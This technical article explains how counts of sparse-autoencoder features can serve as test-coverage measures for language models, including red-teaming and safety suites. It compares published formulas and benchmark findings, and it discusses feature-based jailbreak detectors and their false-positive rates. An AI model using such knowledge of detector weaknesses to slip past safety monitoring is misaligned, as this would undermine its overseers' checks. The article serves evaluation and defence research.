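# Counting activated sparse-autoencoder features as test coverage for language models

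## What are sparse-autoencoder features and test coverage?

Feature coverage measures how thoroughly a set of prompts tests a language model. It relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the model's internal activity. The SAE breaks that activity into a long list of features, many of which a person can recognise as a topic, a style or a situation. The tester counts the features that at least one prompt activates, then writes new prompts to activate the rest.

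Three groups published versions of the idea between December 2025 and May 2026. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) used features to look for concepts that popular benchmarks neglect. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) named the count Feature Activation Coverage, but used it to find gaps in training data rather than in tests. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) treated each active feature as a "micro-capability" and compared benchmarks by the sets of features they activate.

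A test suite is the set of prompts that a tester runs. Some suites are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Others come from red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. Red-teamers often use jailbreak prompts, which get a model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. Bohacek and colleagues name HarmBench and garak as early standardised evaluations of harmful behaviour. A suite can contain a thousand jailbreak prompts that all use the same trick in different words, so its size alone doesn't show how varied the prompts are. Software engineers have a similar problem with their own tests, and one standard way they address it is by measuring coverage.

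### Coverage in ordinary software

Test coverage is the share of a program's code that runs at least once during the tests. Take a function that works out a delivery fee:

```
def fee(total, member):
    price = 5
    if total > 100:
        price = 0
    if member:
        price = price - 2
    return price
```

The test `fee(50, False)` runs four of the six lines in the body, so line coverage is 67 percent. It skips the two lines that change the price and therefore cannot find a mistake in them. Adding `fee(150, False)` and `fee(50, True)` runs every line and takes each "if" both ways, which is called full branch coverage. All three tests return sensible prices, but they miss that a member who spends 150 gets a fee of minus 2.

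A high coverage figure shows only that the tests executed the code. A low one is stronger evidence, because it guarantees that large parts of a product go untested, as Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) wrote on Google's testing blog. They warn engineers against adding low-value tests just to reach a number. To check the tests themselves, they prefer mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in the code and see whether any test fails.

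Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found a moderate to high correlation between a test suite's coverage and how well it finds bugs when they ignored the number of tests in the suite. When they controlled for that number, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate. According to a 2021 review of the paper on It Will Never Work in Theory, the number of tests has most of the predictive value. Any report that high-coverage prompt suites find more failures therefore raises the question of whether those suites also contained more prompts.

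### Neurons as the first unit

Code coverage is close to useless for a neural network because every input passes through much the same arithmetic, and the behaviour depends on numbers that the network learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100 percent code coverage while activating fewer than 10 percent of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. They wanted to reach rare cases that random testing will probably miss, such as an image classifier mistaking a face with a red nose for a car. Their program altered inputs step by step to activate inactive neurons and, at the same time, to make similar networks disagree. It found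 thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered into the guardrail when the picture got slightly darker.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to coverage more likely came from adversarial search, meaning the search for inputs that fool the network. Neuron coverage also seemed too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100 percent neuron coverage.

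*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of neuron coverage. The researchers modified two standard methods for fooling networks so that they also aimed to increase neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight image classifiers and steering networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and finding defects, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage was associated with less natural images. They warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they do not call the measure useless. The warning is relevant to feature coverage because its users also write inputs to raise coverage. Researchers have since tried neuron coverage on language models.

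Part of the trouble may be that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. One Korean sentence is enough to mark that neuron as covered, even if the test suite contains no HTTP requests. Pei and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that one cannot always tie a neuron to a particular object or property. Features looked like a better unit because each ought to stand for one thing, so covering a feature would mean that the suite contains that thing. Researchers disagree about how closely real features match this description.

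### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector for every token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B). The individual numbers are hard for a person to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activation vectors. These directions overlap, but only a few concepts are present at any one token, so the network can usually distinguish them.

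An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes one activation vector, *x*, and processes it in two steps:

```
encoder:  f  = ReLU(W·x + b)
decoder:  x̂  = V·f + c
```

The encoder multiplies *x* by a learned matrix *W*, adds a learned offset *b*, and applies the function ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The output, *f*, holds one value for each feature, and most of the values are zero. The decoder uses *f* to reconstruct the original vector. Each column of *V* is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's value, then adds the results and an offset *c* to get the reconstruction, *x̂*.

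Nobody gives the SAE a list of concepts to look for. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make one quantity small, averaged over a great many activation vectors (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion):

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)
```

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes feature activity with a strength set by λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its training data without separating out anything meaningful.

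Suppose, for example, that activation vectors have just two entries, and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It can build the vector (2.1, 2.1) from 2.1 units of the first feature and 2.1 of the second, or from 3 units of the third alone. Both combinations reconstruct the vector exactly, but the first uses 4.2 units of activity and the second uses 3, so the penalty makes training favour the single feature.

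The penalty also shrinks every positive feature value towards zero, including those of features that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), replaces it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK with *k* set to 50 or 100. The SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), use a function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature's value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature. Their penalty depends on how many features are active instead of the sum of their values.

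The choice between TopK and JumpReLU matters when counting active features. With TopK, practically every token activates the same number of features, whether it appears in a shopping list or a legal argument, while with JumpReLU the number varies from token to token.

### The size of the dictionary

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned for one layer. If superposition is right, the dictionary needs more entries than the layer has neurons, and in practice it has many more. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries are 16 to 64 times as large as the activation vector. For Qwen3-8B that is about 65,000 features, of which fewer than one in 500 is active at any one token.

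Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the largest published examples, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. These dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and were trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The dictionary does not capture the remaining activity, so no count of features can include it.

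The method doesn't determine how many features a dictionary should have. The 1-million-feature dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which activates on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The 34-million-feature dictionary has a feature specifically for the Golden Gate Bridge. A prompt about Paris could activate the first feature but would not activate the second, so switching dictionaries changes what there is to cover.

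### Labels and dead features

Training an SAE produces numbered directions without names, and researchers usually use another language model to name them. They run a large body of text through the original model and the SAE, collect passages that activate a given feature, often the ones that activate it most strongly, and ask the second model what the passages have in common. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, which includes a map of 16,384 labelled features, many of them about programming. Another method labels a feature with the words in the model's output vocabulary that its direction most resembles. According to Shu and colleagues, these output-based labels show more promise for interpreting and controlling what a model writes. Labels based on activating passages suit test prompts better, because the tester needs to know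 which inputs will activate the feature.

Labels can be wrong in ways that mislead testers. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every instance of "stop" scores high on an earlier automatic test because it includes every case where the feature activates, even though it also includes many where the feature doesn't. A tester who trusted that label might write a prompt about a bus stop and fail to activate the feature.

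The strength of the activation matters as well. When Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strong ones all fitted the label closely. Weak ones also occurred on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. If a tester counts any value above zero, a passing mention of another bridge may be enough to mark the Golden Gate Bridge feature as covered.

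Some features never activate. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second training term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues had used a cruder method, resetting dead features during training to match data that the SAE reconstructed badly. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, trained with an extra term similar to Gao and colleagues', have almost no dead features.

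Counting dead features in the total makes a coverage figure misleadingly low. The largest Claude dictionary has 34 million features, and a test suite that activated every feature that isn't dead would still score only about 35 percent. Writing more prompts probably wouldn't raise that score much.

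## How is feature coverage computed?

To compute feature coverage, a tester picks one layer of the model and an SAE for that layer, then runs every prompt in the suite through the model. At each token, the SAE turns the layer's activation vector into one value per feature. The tester reduces each feature's values to a single number per prompt, a step called pooling, and compares that number with an activation threshold to decide whether the prompt activates the feature. The suite covers every feature that at least one prompt activates. The coverage figure is the number of covered features divided by the size of some chosen set of features.

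Bohacek and colleagues estimate that an SAE at one layer adds only a few percent to the compute needed to run a model with 8 billion parameters. But research groups have chosen different layers, pooling methods, thresholds and denominators, and these choices can change which of two test suites has higher coverage.

### Layers and pooling

Li and colleagues measure coverage at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, halfway through the model. They also trained SAEs on layers 8 and 24. The layer 8 SAE reconstructed its activations worst, and the layer 24 SAE gave poorer results on their toxicity task. Bohacek and colleagues used an SAE that the company Goodfire had already released for layer 19 of the same model, so they had no choice of layer. *Qwen-Scope* includes an SAE for every layer, and its safety experiments use layer 30 of 36. Each layer has its own dictionary, so coverage figures from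 two layers are counts of different features even when the model and the prompts are the same.

A 200-token prompt gives each feature 200 values, which are commonly pooled in one of three ways. The first keeps only the value at the last token, where the model has read the whole prompt, but this misses features that were active only earlier. The second takes the maximum over all tokens, so a single word anywhere in the prompt can make a feature count as active. The third averages over the tokens, which favours features that stay active through much of the text. A feature with a value of 6 at one token and 0 elsewhere averages 0.6 in a ten-token prompt and 0.006 in a thousand-token prompt. If a jailbreak prompt hides one harmful sentence in a long story, averaging therefore gives low values to features that are active only in that sentence.

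Taking the maximum over tokens can mark a feature as covered only because it responds to fixed text. Chat models wrap each prompt in a template of system text and role markers, and some features respond to the template. Li and colleagues therefore start counting after the opening part of the template. Repeated wording inside the prompts causes the same problem. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, describe a safeguard, later renamed ConceptGuard, that blocks a prompt when it activates features linked to jailbreaks. All their prompts began with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", and one feature activated most strongly on the word "here" in that opening. Of the 473 features they found with appreciable activity, they classed 339 as junk, meaning that the features responded mainly to stock phrases, punctuation and common function words. Taking the maximum over tokens would mark many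 such features as covered after a handful of prompts, whatever their topic.

### Qwen-Scope: the last token

*Qwen-Scope* offers the simplest of the three published formulas. For a benchmark *D* with prompts *x₁* to *x_N*:

```
F(x)  =  features with a value above 0 at the last token of x
F(D)  =  F(x₁) ∪ F(x₂) ∪ … ∪ F(x_N)
c(n)  =  average of |F(S)| / |F(D)| over random subsets S of n prompts
```

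The vertical bars mean "the number of features in". The denominator is the number of features the full benchmark activates, so the full benchmark always scores 100 percent. The formula measures how quickly additional prompts stop activating new features. If 50 prompts out of 1,000 reach 95 percent, the other 950 add only the remaining 5 percent of features.

Two benchmarks can have the same curve but differ greatly in breadth. The Qwen Team describes two benchmarks of equal size whose coverage grows linearly, one activating 1,000 features in total and the other 2,000. To distinguish them, the team sums *c(n)* over every subset size and divides by |F(D)|. The resulting redundancy score would be half as high for the benchmark with 2,000 features.

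Because only one token is read per prompt, the number of prompts limits the count. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions in the comparison, has 198 questions. If the SAE allows 50 active features per token, the benchmark can activate at most 198 × 50 = 9,900 features, or 15 percent of a 65,536-feature dictionary. It would reach that limit only if no two questions shared a feature. With 100 active features per token, the limit doubles to 19,800. At 50 features per token, a suite needs at least 1,311 prompts to activate the whole dictionary. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, slightly exceeds this minimum with 1,319.

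The ceiling practically disappears when the tester takes the maximum over tokens, because a single 200-token question can then activate up to 10,000 features. With last-token pooling, a comparison between a suite of 200 prompts and one of 2,000 partly reflects their difference in size. Drawing the same number of prompts from each, as *c(n)* allows, gives both suites the same ceiling.

### Feature Activation Coverage: the anchor set

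Li and colleagues wanted a denominator that reflects a task. They start from an anchor set, a reference collection of texts that stands for everything the data ought to cover, and from a list of features that a language model has judged relevant to the task. Their formula is:

```
g_i(x)  =  highest value of feature i at any token of x after the template prefix
F(P)    =  relevant features with g_i(x) > δ for at least one x in the anchor set
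F(Q)    =  relevant features with g_i(x) > δ for at least one x in the tested data
FAC     =  |F(Q)| / |F(P)|
```

The threshold *δ* is 0 by default. The missing features are those in *F(P)* but not in *F(Q)*, and the researchers generate new texts for them. As written, the formula does not restrict *F(Q)* to features that the anchor set also activates, so a varied enough suite could score above 100 percent. Counting only the features that appear in both sets would give a true share of the anchor set's features.

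An anchor set keeps two kinds of features out of the denominator: dead features, which no text activates, and features that ordinary text for the task never activates. But if the anchor set misses a feature, the coverage score won't show whether the test suite misses it too. For toxicity detection, Li and colleagues drew 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that includes red-teaming attempts. If nobody in that sample asked about tampering with medical devices, for example, a suite without such prompts could still score 100 percent.

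The coverage percentages that Li and colleagues report seem to have a narrower denominator than their formula. For toxicity detection, they identified 214 missing features and report that their generated texts covered 81.78 percent, which is 175 out of 214. The other tasks fit the same pattern. For example, a task on a model's survival instinct had seven missing features, and the reported 71.43 percent is five out of seven. The percentages therefore appear to measure the share of missing features that the new texts activated. Coverage of all relevant features in the anchor set would probably be higher, since the starting data had already activated some of them.

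*Qwen-Scope* also gives a formula for safety training data that closely resembles FAC. It takes each feature's maximum activation over tokens, counts the features whose maximum is above 0, and divides by the number of features that a language model judged relevant to safety. The formula uses no anchor set, so a relevant feature stays in the denominator even if no known text activates it. The Qwen Team calls this measure "intentionally coarse" because it doesn't record how often or how strongly the data activate a feature.

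### Competency Gaps: a score for each feature

Bohacek and colleagues do not reduce a suite to one percentage. Their method, Competency Gaps, gives every feature *c* a graded score on each benchmark:

```
s(c, x)   =  average value of feature c over the tokens of x
total(c)  =  sum of s(c, x) over all prompts x in the benchmark
score(c)  =  total(c) / (mean of total over every feature in the dictionary)
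```

A score of 1 means that the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature. For a suite of benchmarks, the researchers average the scores, giving each benchmark equal weight whatever its size. They call a feature missing if its average score is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Of the remaining features, they call the lowest tenth underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented.

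Unlike a yes-or-no count, the graded score can distinguish a benchmark that mentions a subject once from one that covers it at length. But the score is relative: scores on any benchmark always average 1, so if some features' scores rise, others must fall. Adding prompts to a suite can therefore lower a feature's graded score, though it can never reduce the number of features in a union. For example, a hundred new prompts about football will lower the score of every feature unrelated to football. More testing also cannot bring the number of underrepresented features to zero, because a fixed tenth of the non-missing features always counts as underrepresented.

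### How the choices can reverse a comparison

This example uses a dictionary of eight features, four of which concern safety. Suites A and B each contain two ten-token prompts. For simplicity, each feature is active at no more than one token per suite. The table gives each feature's value at that token, marked "last" if the token ends a prompt.

| Feature | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (safety) | 3.0 | 3.0, last |
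| Fraud (safety) | 0.4, last | 2.0, last |
| Self-harm (safety) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Malware (safety) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fiction | 4.0, last | 3.0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 2.0 |
| Sport | 0 | 2.0 |
| Law | 0 | 2.0, last |

With the maximum over tokens, a threshold of 0 and the four safety features as the denominator, suite A wins. Changing any one of these choices makes suite B win:

| Pooling | Threshold | Denominator | Suite A | Suite B |
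|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 4 safety features | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Last token | 0 | 4 safety features | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Maximum | 1 | 4 safety features | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Maximum | 0 | All 8 features | 5/8 = 63% | 7/8 = 88% |

A feature's graded score also depends on how much the suite activates other features. Both suites activate the weapons feature equally strongly. The values in suite A sum to 8, so the average feature has 1.0 and the weapons feature scores 3.0. The values in suite B sum to 16, so the average is 2.0 and the weapons feature scores only 1.5. (All the prompts have the same length, so averaging over tokens doesn't affect the result.)

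Suite A activates the features for all four harms, but three of them only weakly. Weak activations often come from loosely related text, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so suite A may properly test only one harm despite its 100 percent coverage. Suite B probably tests three harms properly but doesn't test malware at all. A tester looking for blind spots would want to know about both weak activations and missing harms, and no single percentage in the table shows both.

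### How high to set the threshold

Even a threshold of 0 is selective when the SAE uses TopK. The SAE that Li and colleagues trained allows only 20 active features per token, so a feature with any positive value ranks above more than 65,000 others. Its activation may still be weak. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cut coverage of their 214 missing toxicity features from 81.8 to 45.8 percent, and raising it to 2 cut coverage to 40.7 percent. Nearly half of the features covered at 0 therefore never reached 1 in the generated texts.

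Raising the threshold doesn't always lower FAC, because the threshold also applies to the anchor set. Features that are only weakly active there drop out of the denominator, and Li and colleagues found fewer missing features at higher thresholds. A tester who raises the threshold may therefore see fewer gaps without adding any prompts.

Using one threshold for the whole dictionary also ignores differences in the features' normal ranges. A value of 2 may be extreme for one feature and routine for another. Aswal and Hudelot set a separate threshold for each feature, trying high percentiles of its observed values, their maximum, and their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

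Most prompts can pass even a strict threshold if one feature only has to exceed it at one token. Aswal and Hudelot tested a rule that blocked a prompt if any of 134 jailbreak features, at any token, exceeded its mean by 3.5 standard deviations. The rule blocked 92.8 percent of harmful prompts, but also 91.2 percent of harmless ones. When they instead required at least eight of the features to exceed a threshold at the same token, the rule blocked 78.8 percent of harmful prompts and 21.6 percent of harmless ones. Coverage counts with maximum pooling have the same weakness as the first rule, so a harmless question can add to the coverage of jailbreak features just as an attack does. The experiment used a small model and an SAE on its first layer, and better features would probably separate the prompts better. A tester can check for the problem by computing the coverage of a set of harmless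 prompts as a baseline.

Li and colleagues also tried two versions of FAC that replace the yes-or-no count with a weight for each feature. One weights a feature by the share of texts that activate it, the other by its average strength. Models trained using either version performed about as well as those trained using the original. This supports using the simple count to choose training data, but it doesn't show which version is best for judging tests.

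### Choosing target features by activation

A general dictionary contains features for recipes, sports results and closing brackets. Bohacek and colleagues still report their main results over the full dictionary, accepting some noise from low-quality and near-duplicate features, because any filter introduces its own selection bias. Someone testing for harmful behaviour usually wants a narrower denominator that includes only the target features. They can choose these features by what activates them or by what their labels mean.

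The Qwen Team's toxicity experiment is a clear case of choosing by activation. The team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half toxic and half clean, and used 4,000 of them to rank every feature by one difference:

```
Δ(f)  =  share of toxic texts that activate f  −  share of clean texts that activate f
```

A text activates a feature if the feature's value is above 0 at any token. The team then kept between one and ten top features per layer and classified each remaining text as toxic if it activated any of them. On English texts, the best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 for both models tested. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and its maximum is 1.) A tenth of the data was enough for about 99 percent of the performance. Features found in English worked fairly well in Russian and French but much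 less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, so features chosen from English texts may be poor targets for a multilingual test suite.

The experiment shows that some features track toxicity closely and can be found without reading their labels. The same ranking is less suitable for finding gaps in a test suite. Suppose one feature responds to insults and is active in 60 percent of toxic texts and 5 percent of clean ones, while another responds to nerve agents and is active in 0.5 percent of toxic texts and no clean ones. The difference is 0.55 for the insult feature and 0.005 for the nerve-agent feature. A top-ten list would include the insult feature, which almost any red-teaming suite already activates, and leave out the nerve-agent feature, which a suite is more likely to miss.

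Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, address this partly by testing features on narrower concepts. They wrote 10,000 pairs of texts on pornography, politics, violence and terror. One text in each pair contains a harmful concept, and a language model rewrote it to remove that concept while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, a request for an image of a girl in "revealing" clothes becomes a request for "modest attire". The researchers then compute two numbers for each feature:

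```
precision  =  concept texts activating f / all texts activating f
recall     =  concept texts activating f / all concept texts
```

A feature qualifies as a candidate if its precision is above 0.75 and its recall is above 0.2. The recall threshold is low because a useful feature often represents only one part of a broader theme.

Selecting features by precision can give a different result from ranking them by the difference in activation rates. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with a harmful text and its rewrite. One feature is active in 90 of the harmful texts and 60 of the rewrites, and a second is active in 30 and 6. The Qwen Team's ranking would put the first feature higher because its difference is larger, 0.30 against 0.24. Weng and colleagues would drop it because its precision is only 0.60, and keep the second, which has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.30. The second is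 the better target for coverage, since a prompt that activates it is more likely to contain the concept.

### Safety inventories

Weng and colleagues then explained and labeled the features that passed, and published an inventory of 1,758 safety features from five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To check an explanation, they had a language model use it to predict which parts of a text would activate the feature, and compared the predictions with the actual activations. With the best of the three models used to write explanations, about 80 percent of explanations had a correlation above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for considering a feature interpretable. The inventory saves testers from sorting through tens of thousands of features, but its labels are approximate.

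The number of features in such an inventory depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same part of layer 17, varying only how many features could be active per token. They found 366 safety features with 20 active per token, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000, although the last SAE reconstructed the model's activations most accurately. A statement that a suite covers half of a model's safety features therefore means little unless readers know which inventory was used.

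An inventory also covers only the subjects its makers chose. Weng and colleagues list subjects still to add, including privacy leakage, self-replication by models and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. A test suite could activate all 1,758 features without containing any prompts written to test these subjects.

### Choosing target features by label

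The alternative is to have a language model read the feature labels. Bohacek and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the labels in batches of 20, with a description of each benchmark, and asked whether activating each feature would plausibly help or hurt accuracy on that benchmark. The share of features judged relevant ranged from 4.9 percent for WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, with a Llama dictionary to 53.1 percent for Natural Questions, a general-knowledge benchmark, with a Gemma dictionary.

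| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B dictionary | Llama 3.1 8B dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.1% | 30.7% |
| AGI Eval | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Social IQA | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| GSM8K | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| WinoGrande | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Some of this variation makes sense, because general-knowledge questions involve more concepts than pronoun puzzles do. But the share for Natural Questions also drops by 22 percentage points when the dictionary changes. The judge also received only 45,199 of the about 65,536 features in a Llama dictionary, so nearly a third were never eligible as targets.

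Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label each feature from ten short passages and rate its relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". They counted features rated "Maybe" or higher as relevant. Two graduate-level annotators then checked samples of the selected features for three tasks. The annotators agreed that 84 to 86 percent were relevant and that 4 to 6 percent were irrelevant. The rest were unclear or disputed. This is good evidence that most of the selected features belong in the denominator. However, the annotators saw only selected features, so their check can't show whether GPT-4o mini rejected relevant ones.

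Labelling errors affect the list of missing features more than the coverage figure. When Li and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the relevance labels, coverage fell from 81.8 to 72.9 percent. The overlap between the original and new lists of missing features, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 66.5 percent. Even if the coverage figure changes little, a tester may therefore be writing prompts for many of the wrong features.

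A feature's label can also fail to match the prompts that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists features that are strongly active on harmful prompts, most of them inactive on jailbreak versions. One has a fitting label, about legal limits on speech and assembly. Others have labels about music artists, health-conscious beverages and Java classes for input and output, and one has no label. A tester who chose targets by activity on harmful prompts would keep the music feature, while a judge reading labels would almost certainly reject it. The label may be wrong, or the feature may respond to wording that harmful prompts share. The obvious way to find out is to read the passages that activate it. The safest targets are features that are active on harmful prompts and also have fitting labels.

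### When one feature belongs to several harms

Testers often want a coverage figure for each kind of harm, such as 80 percent for fraud and 40 percent for hate speech. That requires features that belong mainly to one category. Aswal and Hudelot classed 134 features as rich, meaning that they responded to meaningful content, and assigned each one to categories based on the ten prompts containing its strongest activations. Of the 134, 131 were strongly active for "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". Of the same features, 87 were also active for hate speech and discrimination, 74 for privacy, 70 for misinformation, and 34 for mental health and user safety. Every rich feature fell into more than one category, and the average was about three.

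The categories overlap so much that a count for one of them is almost meaningless. Only three rich features fall outside the illegal-activities category, so at least 84 of the 87 hate-speech features also belong to it. A suite that activated all the hate-speech features would score at least 84 out of 131, or 64 percent, for illegal activities, even if it had no prompts about crime. Likewise, a suite that activated all the privacy features would score at least 54 percent.

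Part of the overlap probably comes from how Aswal and Hudelot assigned the categories. They point out that the illegal activities category, which ranged from shoplifting to terrorism, covered far more of the prompt labels than any other. If half of all prompts belonged to one category, a feature whose top ten prompts were picked at random would have at least one from that category 1,023 times out of 1,024. Their SAE was also small, with 8,192 features, and they trained it on about 1.2 million tokens at the first layer of a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger SAEs on later layers may well separate harms better.

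A tester can check this before reporting figures by category. One way is to run prompts about a single harm and measure how much coverage they produce for the others. Another is to compare activation rates between categories, as the Qwen Team did between toxic and clean texts, and count only the features that are much more active for one harm than for the rest.

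## What does feature coverage show about existing benchmarks?

Bohacek and colleagues used feature coverage to find features that existing benchmarks leave out, so that developers know what to add. The Qwen Team used it to find questions that developers can skip because they activate the same features as other questions. The most convincing results are specific missing topics that someone confirmed by checking the benchmark itself. The summary statistics are harder to interpret, partly because they also depend on how many questions a benchmark has.

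### Features missing from ten benchmarks

The main analysis by Bohacek and colleagues uses Llama 3.1 8B, with Goodfire's SAE at layer 19, and ten benchmarks:

| Subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Natural Questions, Vectara |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH |
| Reasoning | AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA, WinoGrande |
| Ethics and bias | BBQ, CrowS-Pairs |

They repeated it with Gemma 2 2B and a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features. The version that Bohacek and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers five models.

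For Llama, 314 features counted as missing from the suite because their average scores fell below the cut-off of about 0.007. The researchers give this as 1 percent, though it is closer to 0.7 percent of the 45,199 labelled features and 0.5 percent of the whole dictionary. Individual benchmarks missed many more features, at least 30 percent for every one except Vectara.

The suite does so much better partly because the rule is lenient. A feature that never activates in nine of the benchmarks needs a score of only 0.07 in the tenth to avoid being called missing. Vectara, which tests whether a model's summaries stick to the source documents, probably keeps many features from being called missing this way. One of the best-covered features in the suite is about English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams", which seems to reflect the source texts used rather than a deliberate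 choice to test it.

The features with the lowest coverage are more relevant to safety. Many concern the assistant's own behavior, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to role-play. The 314 missing features include ones for regulatory compliance and for explaining the assistant's limitations or why it needs more information.

These gaps are hard to interpret because, for the ten benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues ran the SAE only on the questions. A feature for explaining limitations may activate mainly while the model is writing such an explanation. Another possible example comes from their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. A feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" is missing from the whole suite, even though the suite includes MATH, a large set of competition problems. Either the label is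 wrong or the feature responds to something other than the questions, perhaps the model's own working.

The researchers did include the model's responses when they analysed LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a collection of user conversations in which people choose the better of two answers. A feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the worst covered, so leaving out responses can't be the only reason refusals are poorly covered. The gap in the main suite is also unsurprising, since none of the ten benchmarks is designed to test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

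The researchers looked for gaps within each benchmark's own subject by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of missing features and asking which ones the benchmark should cover. For AGI Eval, a collection of human exam questions, it picked "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". For LogicBench, it picked mathematical and logical concepts "across multiple languages". That gap is hardly a fault, since LogicBench is in English, so a person still has to decide which missing features matter.

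### Confirmed gaps in SWE-Bench and MMLU

Bohacek and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B to examine SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. Features for web development, data plots and code testing had high coverage, while "compilation" and "computer security" had some of the lowest. This fits the benchmark's twelve software projects, which include the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib but no compiler or security project.

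Pairs of features that rarely activate together on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, helped identify topics it doesn't test. One pair was "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict", which suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another combined historical events with Saudi Arabia and the Middle East, which suggested the Arab Spring. A keyword search and manual review found no MMLU questions on either subject. The ordinary coverage count could easily miss such gaps, because one question about Cuban music and another about the Norman invasion would cover both features in the first pair.

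These are the best-supported benchmark findings in the paper because the researchers checked them without relying on the SAE. But any exam leaves out many subjects. Showing that features are good at finding omissions would require comparing the topics suggested by low coverage with those a historian, or a language model without an SAE, would suggest. The same analysis lists "History articles" and "Medical studies and patients" among MMLU's worst-covered features, although MMLU has sections on history and medicine. Those features may respond to the style of an article or a study rather than to its subject.

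### Features on which models do badly

Competency Gaps also estimates how well a model performs where each feature is active. The score is an average of the model's results, weighted by the feature's activation:

```
model score(c)  =  sum of result(x) · s(c, x)  /  sum of s(c, x)
```

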